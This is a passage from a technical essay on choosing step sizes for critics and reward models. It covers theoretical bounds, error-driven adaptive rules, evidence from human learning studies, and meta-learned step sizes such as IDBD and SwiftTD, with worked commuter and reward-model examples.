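Khodadadian also proves a lower bound, for a single number observed through independent, normally distributed noise. Whatever method the learner uses, some path with the given W leads to an expected total error of at least

(1/4096) × (σ²T)^(2/3) × W^(1/3)/κ^(4/3)

This holds even for a method that has all the observations before making its first estimate. The proof divides the run into blocks and gives the target a small triangular bump, either up or down, in each one. The bumps are so faint that any method gets the direction wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two directions.

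Apart from the constant, the lower bound has the same expression as the guarantee for the tuned step size, so both double if W grows eightfold. The constants are far apart, and in the example the guarantee is about 930 while the lower bound is about 0.11. The match therefore shows how the error must scale but very little about its actual size. It also holds only over a range of W, which in the example runs from 0.00000016 to about 312. For persistent noise, Khodadadian proves a similar bound that includes τ^(2/3) and has a constant half as large, so the extra error caused by correlation is also unavoidable.

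The theory treats the target's path as given in advance, which is an important limitation for critics because a policy that trains on a critic moves in response to the critic's errors. Applying the theory to temporal-difference learning also requires a separate estimate for every situation and a simulator that can start from any of them. Using the formula requires knowing W and the noise level.

If the engineer knows what kind of movement to expect, a more exact answer is available. Suppose the target takes a random walk, with independent normal steps of variance σ², and the learner observes it through noise of variance 1. Here σ² is the variance of the drift, not of the noise. The best constant step size is

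α = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²))/2

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) credits this formula to work by Sutton from 1981. It also follows from the Kalman filter, whose step size here is α = P/(P + 1), where P is the filter's uncertainty. P levels off when the αP that each observation removes equals the σ² that drift adds. Substituting P = α/(1 − α) gives α² = σ²(1 − α), whose positive solution is the formula.

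| Standard deviation of drift per step, σ | Best constant step size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.62 |

The top row is the fixed target of the previous section, and there the two positions agree.

A random walk with σ = 0.1 has an expected W of about 100 over 10,000 steps, for which Khodadadian's formula gives a step size of 0.27 instead of 0.095. The formula gives a larger value because it guards against a target that keeps moving in one direction, whereas the steps of a random walk partly cancel. Using the larger step size on the random walk would raise the average squared error from 0.105 to about 0.18.

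### Jitter, forgetting and recent data

The drawback of a constant step size is that the estimate never stops fluctuating, even if the target stops moving. At a step size of 0.058, the remaining variance is 0.03. Khodadadian's formula for a fixed target implies that this variance is about seven times as large if successive errors have a correlation of 0.8.

The usual reply is to let the policy read its values from an averaged copy of the learner. Suppose the learner has a step size of 0.1 and the copy moves 1% of the way towards it at each step. The variance falls from 0.053 in the learner to 0.005 in the copy. But on a target that drifts by 0.01 per step, the learner trails by 0.1 and the copy by 1.1, so the policy gets roughly the values that a step size of 0.01 would give. The advantage is that the learner still has an up-to-date estimate, and an engineer can let the copy catch up to it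 at any time.

Forgetting is a more serious objection. The commuter might have a single weight for bad weather, which is almost always rain and adds 10 minutes. Then one snowy trip adds 60. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 10 to 15, and after twenty more rainy trips it is back to 10.6. A running average over 49 rainy trips and the snowy one would be 11, which still reflects the snowy trip but is no use for predicting another. The commuter needs a separate weight for snow, which rainy trips would leave unchanged. This kind of forgetting comes from sharing weights between cases, and neural networks share nearly all of their weights.

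A learner may also do better if it does not remember everything. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, compared a learner that trains on a mixture of all its past tasks with one that resets at each new task and trains only on current data. Old data give the first learner a head start, but if old and new tasks conflict, they also keep it from reaching the best solution to the current task for as long as that task lasts. Beyond a certain task length, this harm outweighs the head start. In a test with controlled drift, a learner that used a window of recent tasks beat both. Lanzillotta and colleagues limit their conclusion to performance in real time and accept that full retention remains the standard where memory matters for other reasons. That exception may well apply to reward models, whose rare cases can include the harmful answers that developers most want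 them to catch.

A learner can also keep both long-term and short-term memory. Koop reports an experiment by Silver in which a Go program had long-term weights learned from 100,000 earlier games and short-term weights learned afresh during play. Against the weakest setting of the program GnuGo, it won 5% of 200 games with the long-term weights alone, 18% with the short-term weights alone, and 32% with both.

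The most relevant objection for reward models is that a tracking objective follows the most recent data. Suppose the tiny reward model has reached the right value, w = −1, and its step size stays at 0.1. It then receives comparisons from people who choose the longer answer 73% of the time. On average, about 30 of these comparisons raise w to 0, at which point the model no longer penalises padding. With a 1/n schedule and 10,000 earlier comparisons, the same comparisons would move w by about 0.001.

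The update is the same whether people's preferences have really changed, which makes the quick response correct, or the batch was unrepresentative, which makes it a mistake. A defender of tracking can fairly answer that the argument is for a step size above zero, not a large one, and that a slowly drifting preference justifies something like 0.001. At that step size, the 30 comparisons would move w only to about −0.99, and moving it to 0 would take about 3,000 comparisons.

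## The case for letting errors set the step size

With a constant step size, an engineer must choose between a reward model that 30 unusual comparisons can reverse and one that needs 3,000 comparisons to follow a real change in taste. A rule that computes the step size from recent errors postpones that choice. Such rules come mostly from statistics and demand forecasting.

### Counting changes of sign

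Suppose the commuter expects 30 minutes and trips really take about 40. Nearly every error is then positive. Once the estimate is close to 40, errors of both signs turn up in an irregular mixture. Kesten (1958), in *Accelerated Stochastic Approximation*, used this to modify the Robbins–Monro procedure: the more often the corrections have changed sign, the smaller the next step. George and Powell (2006), in *Adaptive stepsizes for recursive estimation with applications in approximate dynamic programming*, write the rule as

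step size = α₀ × a/(b + K)

where α₀, a and b are constants. K is 1 after the first error and 2 after the second, and from then on it rises by 1 whenever the error changes sign. If every error changed sign, this would be an ordinary decaying schedule. A run of errors with the same sign stops the decay.

Kesten proved that the estimate still converges with probability one. But K never falls, so the rule can delay the decline of the step size but not reverse it. With α₀ = 1, a = b = 10, and errors that change sign half the time, the step size is about 0.004 after 5,000 trips. If the bridge then closes, the step size stays at 0.004 as long as every trip is slower than expected.

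Plakhov and Cruz removed this restriction in *A stochastic approximation algorithm with step size adaptation*. In their algorithm, the step size generally rises when two successive corrections point the same way and falls when they point in opposite directions. Even though the step size can grow, the estimate still converges to a fixed target.

Counting sign changes doesn't work for a reward model that learns from one comparison at a time. In the single-weight model, the push is y − σ(w), which is positive whenever the longer answer wins and negative whenever it loses, whatever the weight w is. If the longer answer wins 27% of the time, successive pushes differ in sign about 39% of the time, whether w is at its correct value of −1 or at the wrong value of +1. Kesten's rule then amounts to a somewhat slower 1/n schedule. An engineer can fix this by averaging the pushes over a batch of comparisons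 before checking the sign.

### The ratio of smoothed errors

Trigg and Leach's rule of 1967 uses the size of the errors as well as their sign. It keeps two running averages, both with a constant step size of their own, here 0.1:

S = 0.9 × old S + 0.1 × error

M = 0.9 × old M + 0.1 × |error|

step size = |S|/M

If positive and negative errors cancel, S is close to zero and so is the step size. If all recent errors have the same sign, S and M are nearly equal in size and the step size approaches 1. The rule can therefore raise a step size as well as lower it. In the tiny reward model, the long-run ratio is 0 at w = −1 and 0.76 at w = +1, which is information that sign-counting missed.

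The table covers forty errors, each of size 1. The first twenty alternate in sign, starting with a positive one, and the next twenty are all positive. S starts at 0 and M at 1, and Kesten's constants are the same as above.

| Errors so far | Trigg and Leach | Kesten | 1/n, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all alternating | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 25, the last 5 positive | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
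| 30, the last 10 positive | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 40, the last 20 positive | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.025 |

If the twenty positive errors had come first, Kesten's rule would have held the step size at 0.83 until they ended. The example fixes the errors in advance, as if the target kept moving away. In practice, if the target were stationary, a step size of 0.64 would soon bring the estimate to it. The errors would then vary in sign, and Trigg and Leach's ratio would fall again.

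Perfectly alternating errors also make the rule look better than it is, because real noise produces runs of errors with the same sign. Five random errors in a row share a sign one time in sixteen, and in the table a run of five is enough to raise the step size from 0.05 to 0.38. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the ratio averages about 0.23 no matter how long the target has been still, so the estimate never settles. George and Powell consider this oversensitivity to short runs the rule's main disadvantage. Gardner (2006), updating a 1985 review of research on such forecasting methods, describes a newer adaptive method as the first to show credible gains in accuracy over a fixed step size. This implies that the older adaptive methods, including Trigg and Leach's, had shown no credible gains.

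### Noise or change

These rules all face the same difficulty, because errors of the same size can call for opposite changes in the step size. Suppose a trip that the commuter expected to take 40 minutes takes 60. If a lorry broke down, the commuter should mostly ignore the 20-minute error, but if roadworks have begun, the commuter should revise the estimate at once.

The typical size of the errors doesn't settle the matter either. Consider two commutes whose true average time takes a random walk from day to day:

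| | Typical daily shift in the true average | Typical chance variation | Typical error at the best step size | Best constant step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commute | 1 minute | 9.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| Second commute | 9 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.9 |

The last two columns follow from the Kalman filter. A rule based only on the size of the errors would give both commutes the same step size, which would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

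The order of the errors indicates whether the step size is too small or too large. If it is too small to keep up with the target's movement, the estimate lags and successive errors tend to have the same sign. If it is too large, the estimate moves too far in response to chance deviations, and the next error tends to have the opposite sign. This is why Kesten, Trigg and Leach, and Plakhov and Cruz all look at the signs of the errors. But the learner has to make several errors before a pattern is visible.

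### Estimating bias and noise separately

George and Powell start from the step size that would be best if the learner knew how wrong it was. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one observation, and let β be the bias, meaning the gap between the current target and the average value of the old estimate. Let λσ² be the variance of the old estimate. The step size that minimises the expected squared error is

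α = (β² + λσ²)/(β² + λσ² + σ²)

This has the same form as the Kalman filter's P/(P + σ²), with the expected squared error of the old estimate in place of P. The formula gives exactly 1/n when there is no bias and the first step size is 1, and it gives 1 when there is no noise.

After 100 observations of a fixed target, λ is 0.01, and with no bias the step size is about 0.01. If the target then moves by one standard deviation of the noise, β² equals σ² and the step size jumps to 0.5. A move one-tenth as large raises it only to 0.02. The formula therefore raises the step size sharply only when the bias is large compared with the noise.

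The learner doesn't know β or σ², so the algorithm estimates them. Its estimate of β is a running average of the errors. To estimate σ², it takes a running average of the squared errors, subtracts β² and divides by 1 + λ. These averages need a step size too, which George and Powell let settle at 0.05 after trying several values. In their simulations, the estimated bias usually differed from the true bias by at most half the standard deviation of the noise. That is accurate enough to detect a large move, but if the target is still and λ = 0.01, a mistake of half a standard deviation would by itself raise the step size from 0.01 to about 0.2.

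They tested the rules on series that stay almost flat, rise steeply after about 50 observations and then level off. With a noise variance of 1, the average squared error after 75 observations was 30.4 for the 1/n rule, 0.26 for Kesten's rule and 0.21 for their own rule. Kesten's good result depends on the change coming early. His rule's step size would still be near 0.28 after 50 observations, but after 5,000 it would be far too small for the estimate to catch up.

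Adaptive rules respond mostly to noise when it hides the underlying movement. With a noise variance of 100, the best rule on the same series was a schedule that starts like 1/n and levels off at 0.1. Its error was 6.5, against 8.3 for George and Powell's rule and 11.2 for Kesten's. On series that rise from the start, a plain power schedule had the lowest error at this noise level, 3.5, which was less than half that of George and Powell's rule.

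The most relevant test for critics was a stock-ordering problem with more than 500 values to learn. In one version, all the demand came in the last of 20 periods. Each value depends on estimates for later periods, so the targets for early periods don't change until the effect of the final demand has spread back to them. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 40 observations per value, the 1/n schedule left an average error of 53%, while George and Powell's rule left 1.6%. Their rule gives each value its own step size, which helps because a single schedule can't suit values whose targets start moving at different times. The advantage was much smaller when demand came in every period, and after 60 observations their rule's error was 2.65%, slightly worse than the 2.05% from a schedule that decays more slowly than 1/n.

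The theory for error-driven step sizes is less complete than for fixed schedules. George and Powell proved that on a fixed target their step size never falls below 1/n. In a thousand simulated runs it also never exceeded 10/n. That upper limit would guarantee convergence if it always held, but they could not prove it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence theorem for critics does not cover any of these rules.

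### Restarting the count after a surprise

A change-point method assumes that the target stays still for long periods and then jumps. Between jumps, 1/n is the right schedule. After a jump, the earlier observations describe the old target, so the learner should discard them and restart at n = 1.

Belgacem's rule, which George and Powell also review, does this with Trigg and Leach's ratio. The step size is 1/K, and K rises by 1 after each observation but returns to 1 when the ratio reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the forty errors in the table, K resets at the eighth positive error in the second half. The step size then jumps to 1, its maximum, and the estimate moves all the way to the latest observation.

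A Bayesian learner can weigh the possibility of a jump instead of waiting for a threshold. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the target has just changed is

P(change) = hu/(hu + (1 − h)f)

Here h is the probability of a change before any given observation, f is the density of the observed value if nothing has changed, and u is its density if something has. Suppose the commuter has averaged 40 minutes over 49 trips, changes come about once in 50 trips, and after a change any time from 20 to 80 minutes is equally likely. If the next trip takes 60 minutes, the probability of a change is 93% when trips normally vary by 5 minutes and 6% when they normally vary by 10.

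The best estimate averages the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The step size should be about 1 if the roads have changed and 1/50 if they haven't, so the commuter should use a step size of about 0.93 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The commuter can calculate this after only one trip, but must know the noise level. A commuter who believed that trips vary by 5 minutes when they vary by 10 would make a large revision after about one trip in twenty, even if the roads hadn't changed.

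### Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people and animals. The Pearce–Hall rule, which comes from theories of animal conditioning, holds that surprising outcomes speed up later learning and expected ones slow it down. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, give a common modern version:

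new η = ω × old η + (1 − ω) × |error|

The learner multiplies each error by η and a constant. ω, a number from 0 to 1, sets how slowly η changes.

This rule can raise a step size, but it ignores the sign of the errors, so it raises it for noise as well as for real change. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 at random half the time and an animal correctly expects 0.5. Every error has a size of 0.5, so η settles at 0.5 and the expectation keeps jumping, although there is nothing left to learn.

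Behrens and colleagues (2007) proposed a model that separates the two. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) describes it as two linked random walks, one for the quantity to be learned and one for the speed at which that quantity drifts, called volatility. An ideal learner estimates both and uses a larger step size when volatility is high. Behrens and colleagues found that people also used larger step sizes when reward probabilities kept changing than when they were stable.

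Many later experiments support this. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports average step sizes of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, people learned about wins and losses at the same time and adjusted the step size for each separately, using a higher one for whichever was volatile. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports a similar pattern in rats, whose step sizes across 2,630 blocks were higher in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten. A schedule that only falls could not produce this pattern, because the step size has to rise again at the start of each block.

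The most direct measurements come from Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*. They had 96 people track a hidden quantity with a slider, so they could calculate a step size from every movement instead of inferring an average from choices. In one task, people estimated the position of a hidden snowball thrower from where the snowballs landed. When the thrower moved, the step size jumped to nearly 1 at the first snowball and then dropped, much as it would in a change-point method. In the other task, people estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from single blue or yellow results. After a change, the step size rose more gradually and was still above its earlier level at the eighth result. Both patterns closely matched the ideal learner's. They differed because one colour gives far less information about a proportion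 than one snowball gives about a position. Individual comparisons in reward modelling are more like the colours, so even an ideal change-point method could not recognise a change in preferences from one surprising answer.

The evidence that people lower their step size when noise increases is much weaker. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose between two shapes with varying wins and losses, in six blocks of 60 trials. They varied volatility and noise independently. Volatile blocks with little noise and stable blocks with a lot of noise had a similar range of outcomes, so participants could distinguish them only by the order of the outcomes. Step sizes rose with volatility but showed no overall response to noise, and in stable blocks more noise raised them.

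To find out why, Pulcu and Browning built an ideal Bayesian learner for the task, which responded correctly to both noise and volatility. They then made its estimates of the two coarser, at the extreme allowing only "high" and "low". The coarser version behaved much like the participants and misattributed some noise to volatility. A version that could not follow changes in noise at all did not reproduce their behaviour, so people probably do estimate noise, but imprecisely.

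The response to volatility can also depend on the level of noise. In McCoy and Lawson (2025), *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, people looked for a coin under one of two cups, and the better cup switched three or seven times per block. In two experiments, with 80 and 160 people, volatility raised the step size after losses, but only when noise was low. The same effect appeared after wins only in the first experiment.

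In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025) had 181 adolescents and adults pick apples from trees that gradually ran out, choosing each time whether to stay or to spend six seconds moving on. In the volatile orchard, rich and poor periods alternated every 30 choices. Simulations showed that a higher step size was best there, but people used a higher one in the stable orchard, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. People adapted by choosing more randomly in the volatile orchard, and those who did so most collected slightly more apples. These step sizes come from fitting a model to choices, with randomness as a second adjustable number, so they are less direct than the slider measurements. Still, a learner can respond to change by exploring more as well as by updating faster.

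*Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* (Bi, Grohn and colleagues, 2026) found yet another pattern, this time for physical effort. It analysed 28 people who squeezed a hand grip without being told how much force each trial required. Both noise and volatility lowered the step size. Bi and colleagues suggest that frequent changes may encourage people to save energy, or may leave them too little time to form precise expectations. They excluded the trials on which the average force changed and the trial after each, so the result provides little evidence about the immediate response to a change, when an error-driven rule matters most.

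### What this means for artificial learners

The human studies show that a learner can learn more slowly while its target is stable and speed up again after a change, using little more than its own errors. They don't show that a critic or reward model should copy people. Participants followed one or two quantities for a few hundred trials, and Foucault and Meyniel told their participants that hidden changes would occur. A critic adjusts thousands or millions of weights, and some of its errors come from its own later estimates.

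Pulcu and Browning's coarsened learner is more informative because it is an algorithm. Its mistakes show that a learner with the right rule can still speed up at the wrong time if it estimates the noise poorly. George and Powell saw a similar failure in engineering rules. Among the adaptive methods whose response to noise they compared, only their own and an adapted Kalman filter lowered the step size as noise increased. In a reward model, a rule that confuses noise (disagreement between the people who supply comparisons) with change (a shift in what they want) would make the model learn fastest from the people who agree least. It would also let anyone who can supply surprising comparisons speed up the model's learning.

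An error-driven rule can't help a reward model once developers stop collecting comparisons, because the rule then has no errors to respond to, however much people's preferences have changed.

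## The case for learning the step sizes

An error-driven rule still needs hand-picked constants, such as the 0.1 in Trigg and Leach's running averages, and its formula stays the same whether or not the resulting step sizes improve the predictions. *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) proposed learning the step sizes instead. Its algorithm, IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), gives each weight its own step size and adjusts it by gradient descent on the same prediction error that trains the weights.

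### How IDBD works

IDBD applies to a linear learner, which predicts with a weighted sum of features. Suppose the commuter adds a third feature to distance and rain, the last digit on the first bus that passes. It is useless, but the commuter doesn't know that yet. Each weight w has a step size α, stored as its logarithm β, and a trace h of its own recent changes. For an observation with feature value x and error δ, IDBD makes four updates to each weight's numbers, in this order:

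1. new β = old β + θ × δ × x × h
2. α = e^β
3. new w = old w + α × δ × x
4. new h = old h × (1 − αx²) + α × δ × x

Line 1 compares the new push on the weight, δ × x, with the trace of earlier pushes. If they have the same sign, β rises, because a larger step size would have brought the weight to its target sooner. If the signs differ, the weight has probably overshot, and β falls. The meta step size θ sets how fast this happens. Line 2 turns the logarithm back into a step size, which keeps the step size positive and makes each change proportional to its current value. Line 3 is the usual update. Line 4 adds the latest change to the trace and lets older changes fade. If the bracket in line 4 becomes negative, the algorithm replaces it with zero.

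Suppose it rains on three trips, and each takes 10 minutes longer than predicted. The rain weight has a step size of 0.1 and an empty trace, and θ is 0.001. The first trip sets the trace to 1 and doesn't change the step size. The second adds 0.001 × 10 × 1 = 0.01 to β, which raises the step size to 0.101, and the third raises it to 0.103. If the second trip had been 10 minutes shorter than predicted, the step size would have fallen to 0.099.

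The rule follows from the squared error, ½δ². A change in β affects this loss only through w, so the slope of the loss with respect to β is −δxh, where h is the rate at which w changes with β. A small step downhill is then θδxh, which gives line 1.

Line 4 comes from working out how a slightly higher β throughout would change the new weight, where new w = old w + e^β × δx. The old weight would already have been higher, which contributes h. The step size would be larger, which contributes αδx. The higher old weight would also have raised the prediction by xh and so reduced the error by xh, which subtracts αx²h from the update. The total is h + αδx − αx²h. The derivation ignores the small effect that one weight's step size has on the other weights through the shared error.

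Sutton also interprets IDBD as an incremental form of hold-one-out cross-validation, because each observation tests weights trained only on earlier ones. Like Kesten's rule, IDBD uses the signs of successive errors, but it does so for each weight separately and tests whether the change would have helped.

A long run of updates in the same direction can make a step size grow until the learner diverges. Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* that Sutton originally suggested limiting each change in β to ±2 and capping the step sizes. The engineer then has to choose these limits as well as θ.

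### Settling some weights and not others

Degris and colleagues tested whether IDBD can identify which weights need to keep changing. Their learner predicted a number from 20 random inputs. Fifteen of the true weights were always 0, the other five were +1 or −1, and every 20 observations one of the five changed sign. They compared IDBD with an "oracle" that held the fifteen constant weights at 0 from the start and used the best step size for the other five. Over 200,000 observations, IDBD did as well as the oracle. A single shared step size did much worse. Adam and RMSProp, two standard methods that scale each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, did slightly worse than the shared step size.

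Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) reran the task in *Learning to Forget*. The average squared error was 3.63 with one shared step size and 1.49 with IDBD. Always predicting zero would give 5. When they added noise of variance 1 to the target, the errors were 5.12 and 2.94, each including 1 from the noise that no learner could have removed.

The idle weights do so much harm because the best step size shrinks as more weights learn. With random normal inputs of variance 1 and no noise, one observation multiplies the average squared error of d learning weights by 1 − 2α + α²(d + 2). The best step size is 1/(d + 2), which removes a fraction 1/(d + 2) of that error. Each observation therefore removes at most 1/22 of the error if all twenty weights learn, compared with 1/7 if only the five moving weights learn.

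RMSProp can't make this distinction. All the inputs have the same variance and all the weights share one error, so every weight ends up with about the same step size. Degris and colleagues also ran a version with one constant weight and one that flips, for which the best step sizes are 0 and about 0.33, respectively. RMSProp moved the two step sizes up or down together, and in two of three runs it finished farther from the best pair than it had started.

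Their other test has a single weight, which tracks a target that moves in a random walk and is observed with noise of variance 1. Every 50,000 observations, they drew a new standard deviation for the drift, between 0 and 3. IDBD's step size followed the best step size as it changed, while RMSProp's moved in the opposite direction. For example, if the standard deviation of the drift rises from 0.1 to 3, the best constant step size rises from 0.095 to 0.91. But the typical error also grows, from about 1.05 to at least 3.3, and RMSProp divides by the typical size of the gradient, so it cuts the step size to less than a third of its earlier value.

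IDBD's main practical weakness is its sensitivity to scale. When Degris and colleagues varied the flipping weights from ten times smaller to ten times larger, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best shared step size for ordinary gradient descent did not change. Line 1 multiplies the error by the trace, and both grow in proportion to the target, so a hundredfold range in the target should change the best θ by a factor of 10,000, which would account for four of the five orders of magnitude.

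The commuter could run into this just by switching from minutes to seconds. The error on the second rainy trip becomes 600 and the trace 60, so with the same θ, line 1 would add 36 to β instead of 0.01. Sutton's limit would reduce that to 2, but the step size would still grow more than sevenfold after one trip. Changing the scale of the reward has the same effect on a critic.

If θ is suitable, IDBD can let one part of a component settle while another keeps learning. A reward model might have one weight for correct arithmetic, which people always want, and another for length, on which their preferences vary. A schedule or a hard freeze treats both weights alike, but IDBD could shrink the step size for arithmetic and keep the one for length large. Koop's thesis extended IDBD to classification, which has the same form as learning from comparisons.

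IDBD also avoids a problem that time-based schedules cause for rare features. When x is 0, all four lines leave the weight's numbers unchanged, so a thousand rainy trips don't shrink the step size of a weight for snow. Under a 1/n schedule that counts every trip, the snow weight would be nearly frozen before the second snowfall.

However, IDBD sets each weight's step size based only on how that weight's errors have behaved so far, so it can't distinguish a preference that will never change from one that hasn't changed yet.

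Ramesh and colleagues argue that a learner should also learn how fast to forget. Their algorithm, FADE, uses the same kind of gradient to adjust weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero at every update and is separate from step-size decay. On the noiseless flipping task, FADE learned to erase about 90% of each irrelevant weight per observation but only about 2% of each relevant one. Combining it with IDBD reduced the error from 1.49 to 1.25. Forgetting is a second way to correct a wrong weight, but it can only move the weight towards zero. In the tiny reward model, it could take w from +1 to 0 but not on to −1.

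### Critics with learned step sizes

Kearney and colleagues adapted IDBD to critics by replacing δ with the temporal-difference error, and called the result TIDBD. They derived versions whose gradient includes the effect of the weights on the target, and versions that ignore it, as ordinary temporal-difference learning does. TIDBD learned which features were relevant on a simulated grid and on a prediction task with a real robot.

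Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024), in *SwiftTD*, found a flaw in TIDBD. Many critics use an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently active features, so that one reward can correct several earlier estimates. TIDBD uses the trace to train the weights but trains the step sizes on the one-step error alone, so it can fail to raise the step sizes of useful features. SwiftTD trains both on the same multi-step target. In a comparison in the same paper, ignoring the effect of the weights on the target also worked better on average.

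SwiftTD adds a limit on the total correction made by each update. For a linear learner, the fraction of the error that an update removes is the sum of αx² over all features, where α is a feature's step size and x is its value. If 1,000 features with x = 1 are active, each with a step size of 0.01, the sum is 10 and the new prediction overshoots the target by nine times the original error. When the sum exceeds the limit, which is 0.5 by default, SwiftTD scales the update down and lowers the step sizes of the active features.

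Javed and colleagues used SwiftTD to predict future rewards in Atari games over two hours of play, from about 113,000 features. In every game, its error was lower than that of the same method with one fixed step size, in some by a factor of ten. They tuned both methods separately for each game. Without learned step sizes, SwiftTD did worse in all games but one. Without the limit on the correction, it diverged in two games at every setting they tried. Agents that had already finished training played the games, so the experiment doesn't show how well SwiftTD works when the policy is still changing.

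In *Swift-Sarsa*, Javed and Sutton (2025) use the learned values to choose actions. In their test, the agent receives up to 60,000 inputs, of which two matter and the rest are noise whose frequency drifts. Over 300,000 steps, the agent came close to the best possible average reward for a wide range of settings, although it did worse with more noise inputs. The task is artificially simple because an agent that acts at random sometimes finds the right action, and a linear learner can represent the best policy.

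Elelimy and White (2026) identify a subtler problem in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most implementations keep the step size outside the eligibility trace and multiply by its current value. Suppose a feature is active when its step size is 0.1, and the reward it helped to predict arrives 50 steps later, when the step size has fallen to 0.01. The feature then gets a tenth of the correction it should. Elelimy and White prove that the step size has to go into the trace when the feature is active. Otherwise the total update differs from the intended one, and even a linear critic can converge to a different answer. Learning the step sizes therefore affects what a critic converges to as well as how fast. TIDBD has this fault too, whereas SwiftTD puts the step size in the trace.

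### Neural networks

IDBD's derivation assumes a linear learner, so the usual compromise is to apply IDBD only to the last layer of a network, which is linear in the features that earlier layers compute. Javed and colleagues applied SwiftTD this way to a network with one convolutional layer, and it reduced the error in almost all Atari games. They mention encouraging preliminary results with deeper networks but give no numbers.

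Ramesh and colleagues applied FADE in the same way. In one test, a network classified handwritten characters one at a time, and the labels changed meaning every 2,500 images. FADE averaged 81% accuracy, against 61% for the best earlier method. But a fixed weight decay on the last layer alone reached 80% when they tuned it well, so the benefit of learning the rate was mostly that they didn't have to tune it. Large reward models usually end in a linear layer too, so the same approach could work for them, but the experiments cover only regression, classification and critics.

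*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) extends learned step sizes to whole networks. An engineer divides the weights into one or more blocks, and the method learns a step size for each. It aims to reduce a discounted sum of all future losses, and IDBD is a special case of a simplified version. On image classification and language modelling, the results were competitive with the best hand-designed schedules, and the learned step sizes rose and then fell much as engineers' schedules do. Because the experiments used fixed datasets, they show that a learned step size can help a network converge well, but not that it can restart learning in a network that has stopped.

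Two methods from 2026 improve critics without learning the step size from its effect on later error. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same step size can produce a large or a small change in a network's output, depending on the gradient. They instead fix the fraction η of the temporal-difference error that each update should remove and solve for the step size:

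α = η/‖∇V‖²

Here ‖∇V‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of the critic's estimate with respect to its weights. If η is 0.1, the step size is 0.002 when that sum is 50 and rises to 0.02 when the sum falls to 5. The step size is constant when measured in units of output, so the method keeps a critic from freezing but can't let some parts settle while others keep learning. In tests where the agent learned from each experience once, as it arrived, the method often matched those that store experiences and train on them repeatedly.

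Elelimy and White's optimizer, FSD, also limits how far each update changes the network's outputs, and it keeps the step sizes inside the eligibility trace. It beat both plain gradient descent and Adam with the step size outside the trace. In most simulated robot control environments, agents using FSD matched or beat PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from stored batches. These are among the strongest results for deep critics that learn from a continuous stream, and neither method meta-learns its step sizes. The evidence for meta-learned step sizes is much stronger for linear learners than for deep ones.

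### How a learned step size can freeze

Weights can still freeze under IDBD, even though it can raise a step size as well as lower it. The trace h is a sum of past updates, each proportional to the step size, so a weight with a tiny step size has a tiny trace, and line 1 hardly changes β however large the errors are.

Take a single weight with x = 1, a steady error δ and an empty trace. After n observations the trace is about αδn, so β has risen by about θδ²αn²/2. The step size doubles when that reaches 0.69, which gives

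n ≈ √(1.39/(θδ²α))

With θ = 0.01 and an error of 2, a step size of 0.0001 takes about 590 observations to double for the first time, and a step size of 0.000001 takes about 5,900. These estimates are slightly too high because they hold the step size fixed while the trace builds. The full rule gives about 560 and 5,560.

The tiny reward model starts with this kind of error, since w is +1 and should be −1. The error shrinks as w moves, and the step size grows faster as the trace grows. The table shows how many observations it takes to halve the error by moving w from +1 to 0.

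| Starting step size | IDBD, θ = 0.01 | Step size fixed at its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 1,200 | about 6,900 |
| 0.000001 | about 11,300 | about 693,000 |

IDBD is slow to raise a step size that has decayed, but the reward model still adapts far faster than it would if the step size stayed where it was. Most of the delay comes at the start, when the reward model looks frozen and the trace is still building up. The calculation uses exact errors, whereas with real comparisons, random pushes in both directions would partly hide the steady one.

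The simplest remedy is a floor, or minimum, on every step size. A floor of 0.001 would cut the wait for the first doubling to about 190 observations. But every weight at the floor keeps picking up noise, which matters when there are many such weights. In the larger Swift-Sarsa test, about 3,000 noise inputs are typically active at once. With a floor of 0.001, their step sizes would add up to 3, enough to overshoot the target badly on every update. Javed and Sutton's pseudocode uses a floor of e⁻¹⁵, about 0.0000003, so the same inputs add up to only 0.001. At that value, though, plain IDBD would need more than 10,000 observations for its first doubling in the example.

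SwiftTD and Swift-Sarsa avoid most of that wait because they divide the change in β by the current step size. Javed and colleagues added the division to make the update independent of scale, but it also cancels the factor that slows reopening. If IDBD used it in the example above, the first doubling would take seven observations from either starting point. The division equally magnifies the effect of random errors on a tiny step size, so a weight that has settled correctly is also easier to disturb.

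### Short-horizon bias

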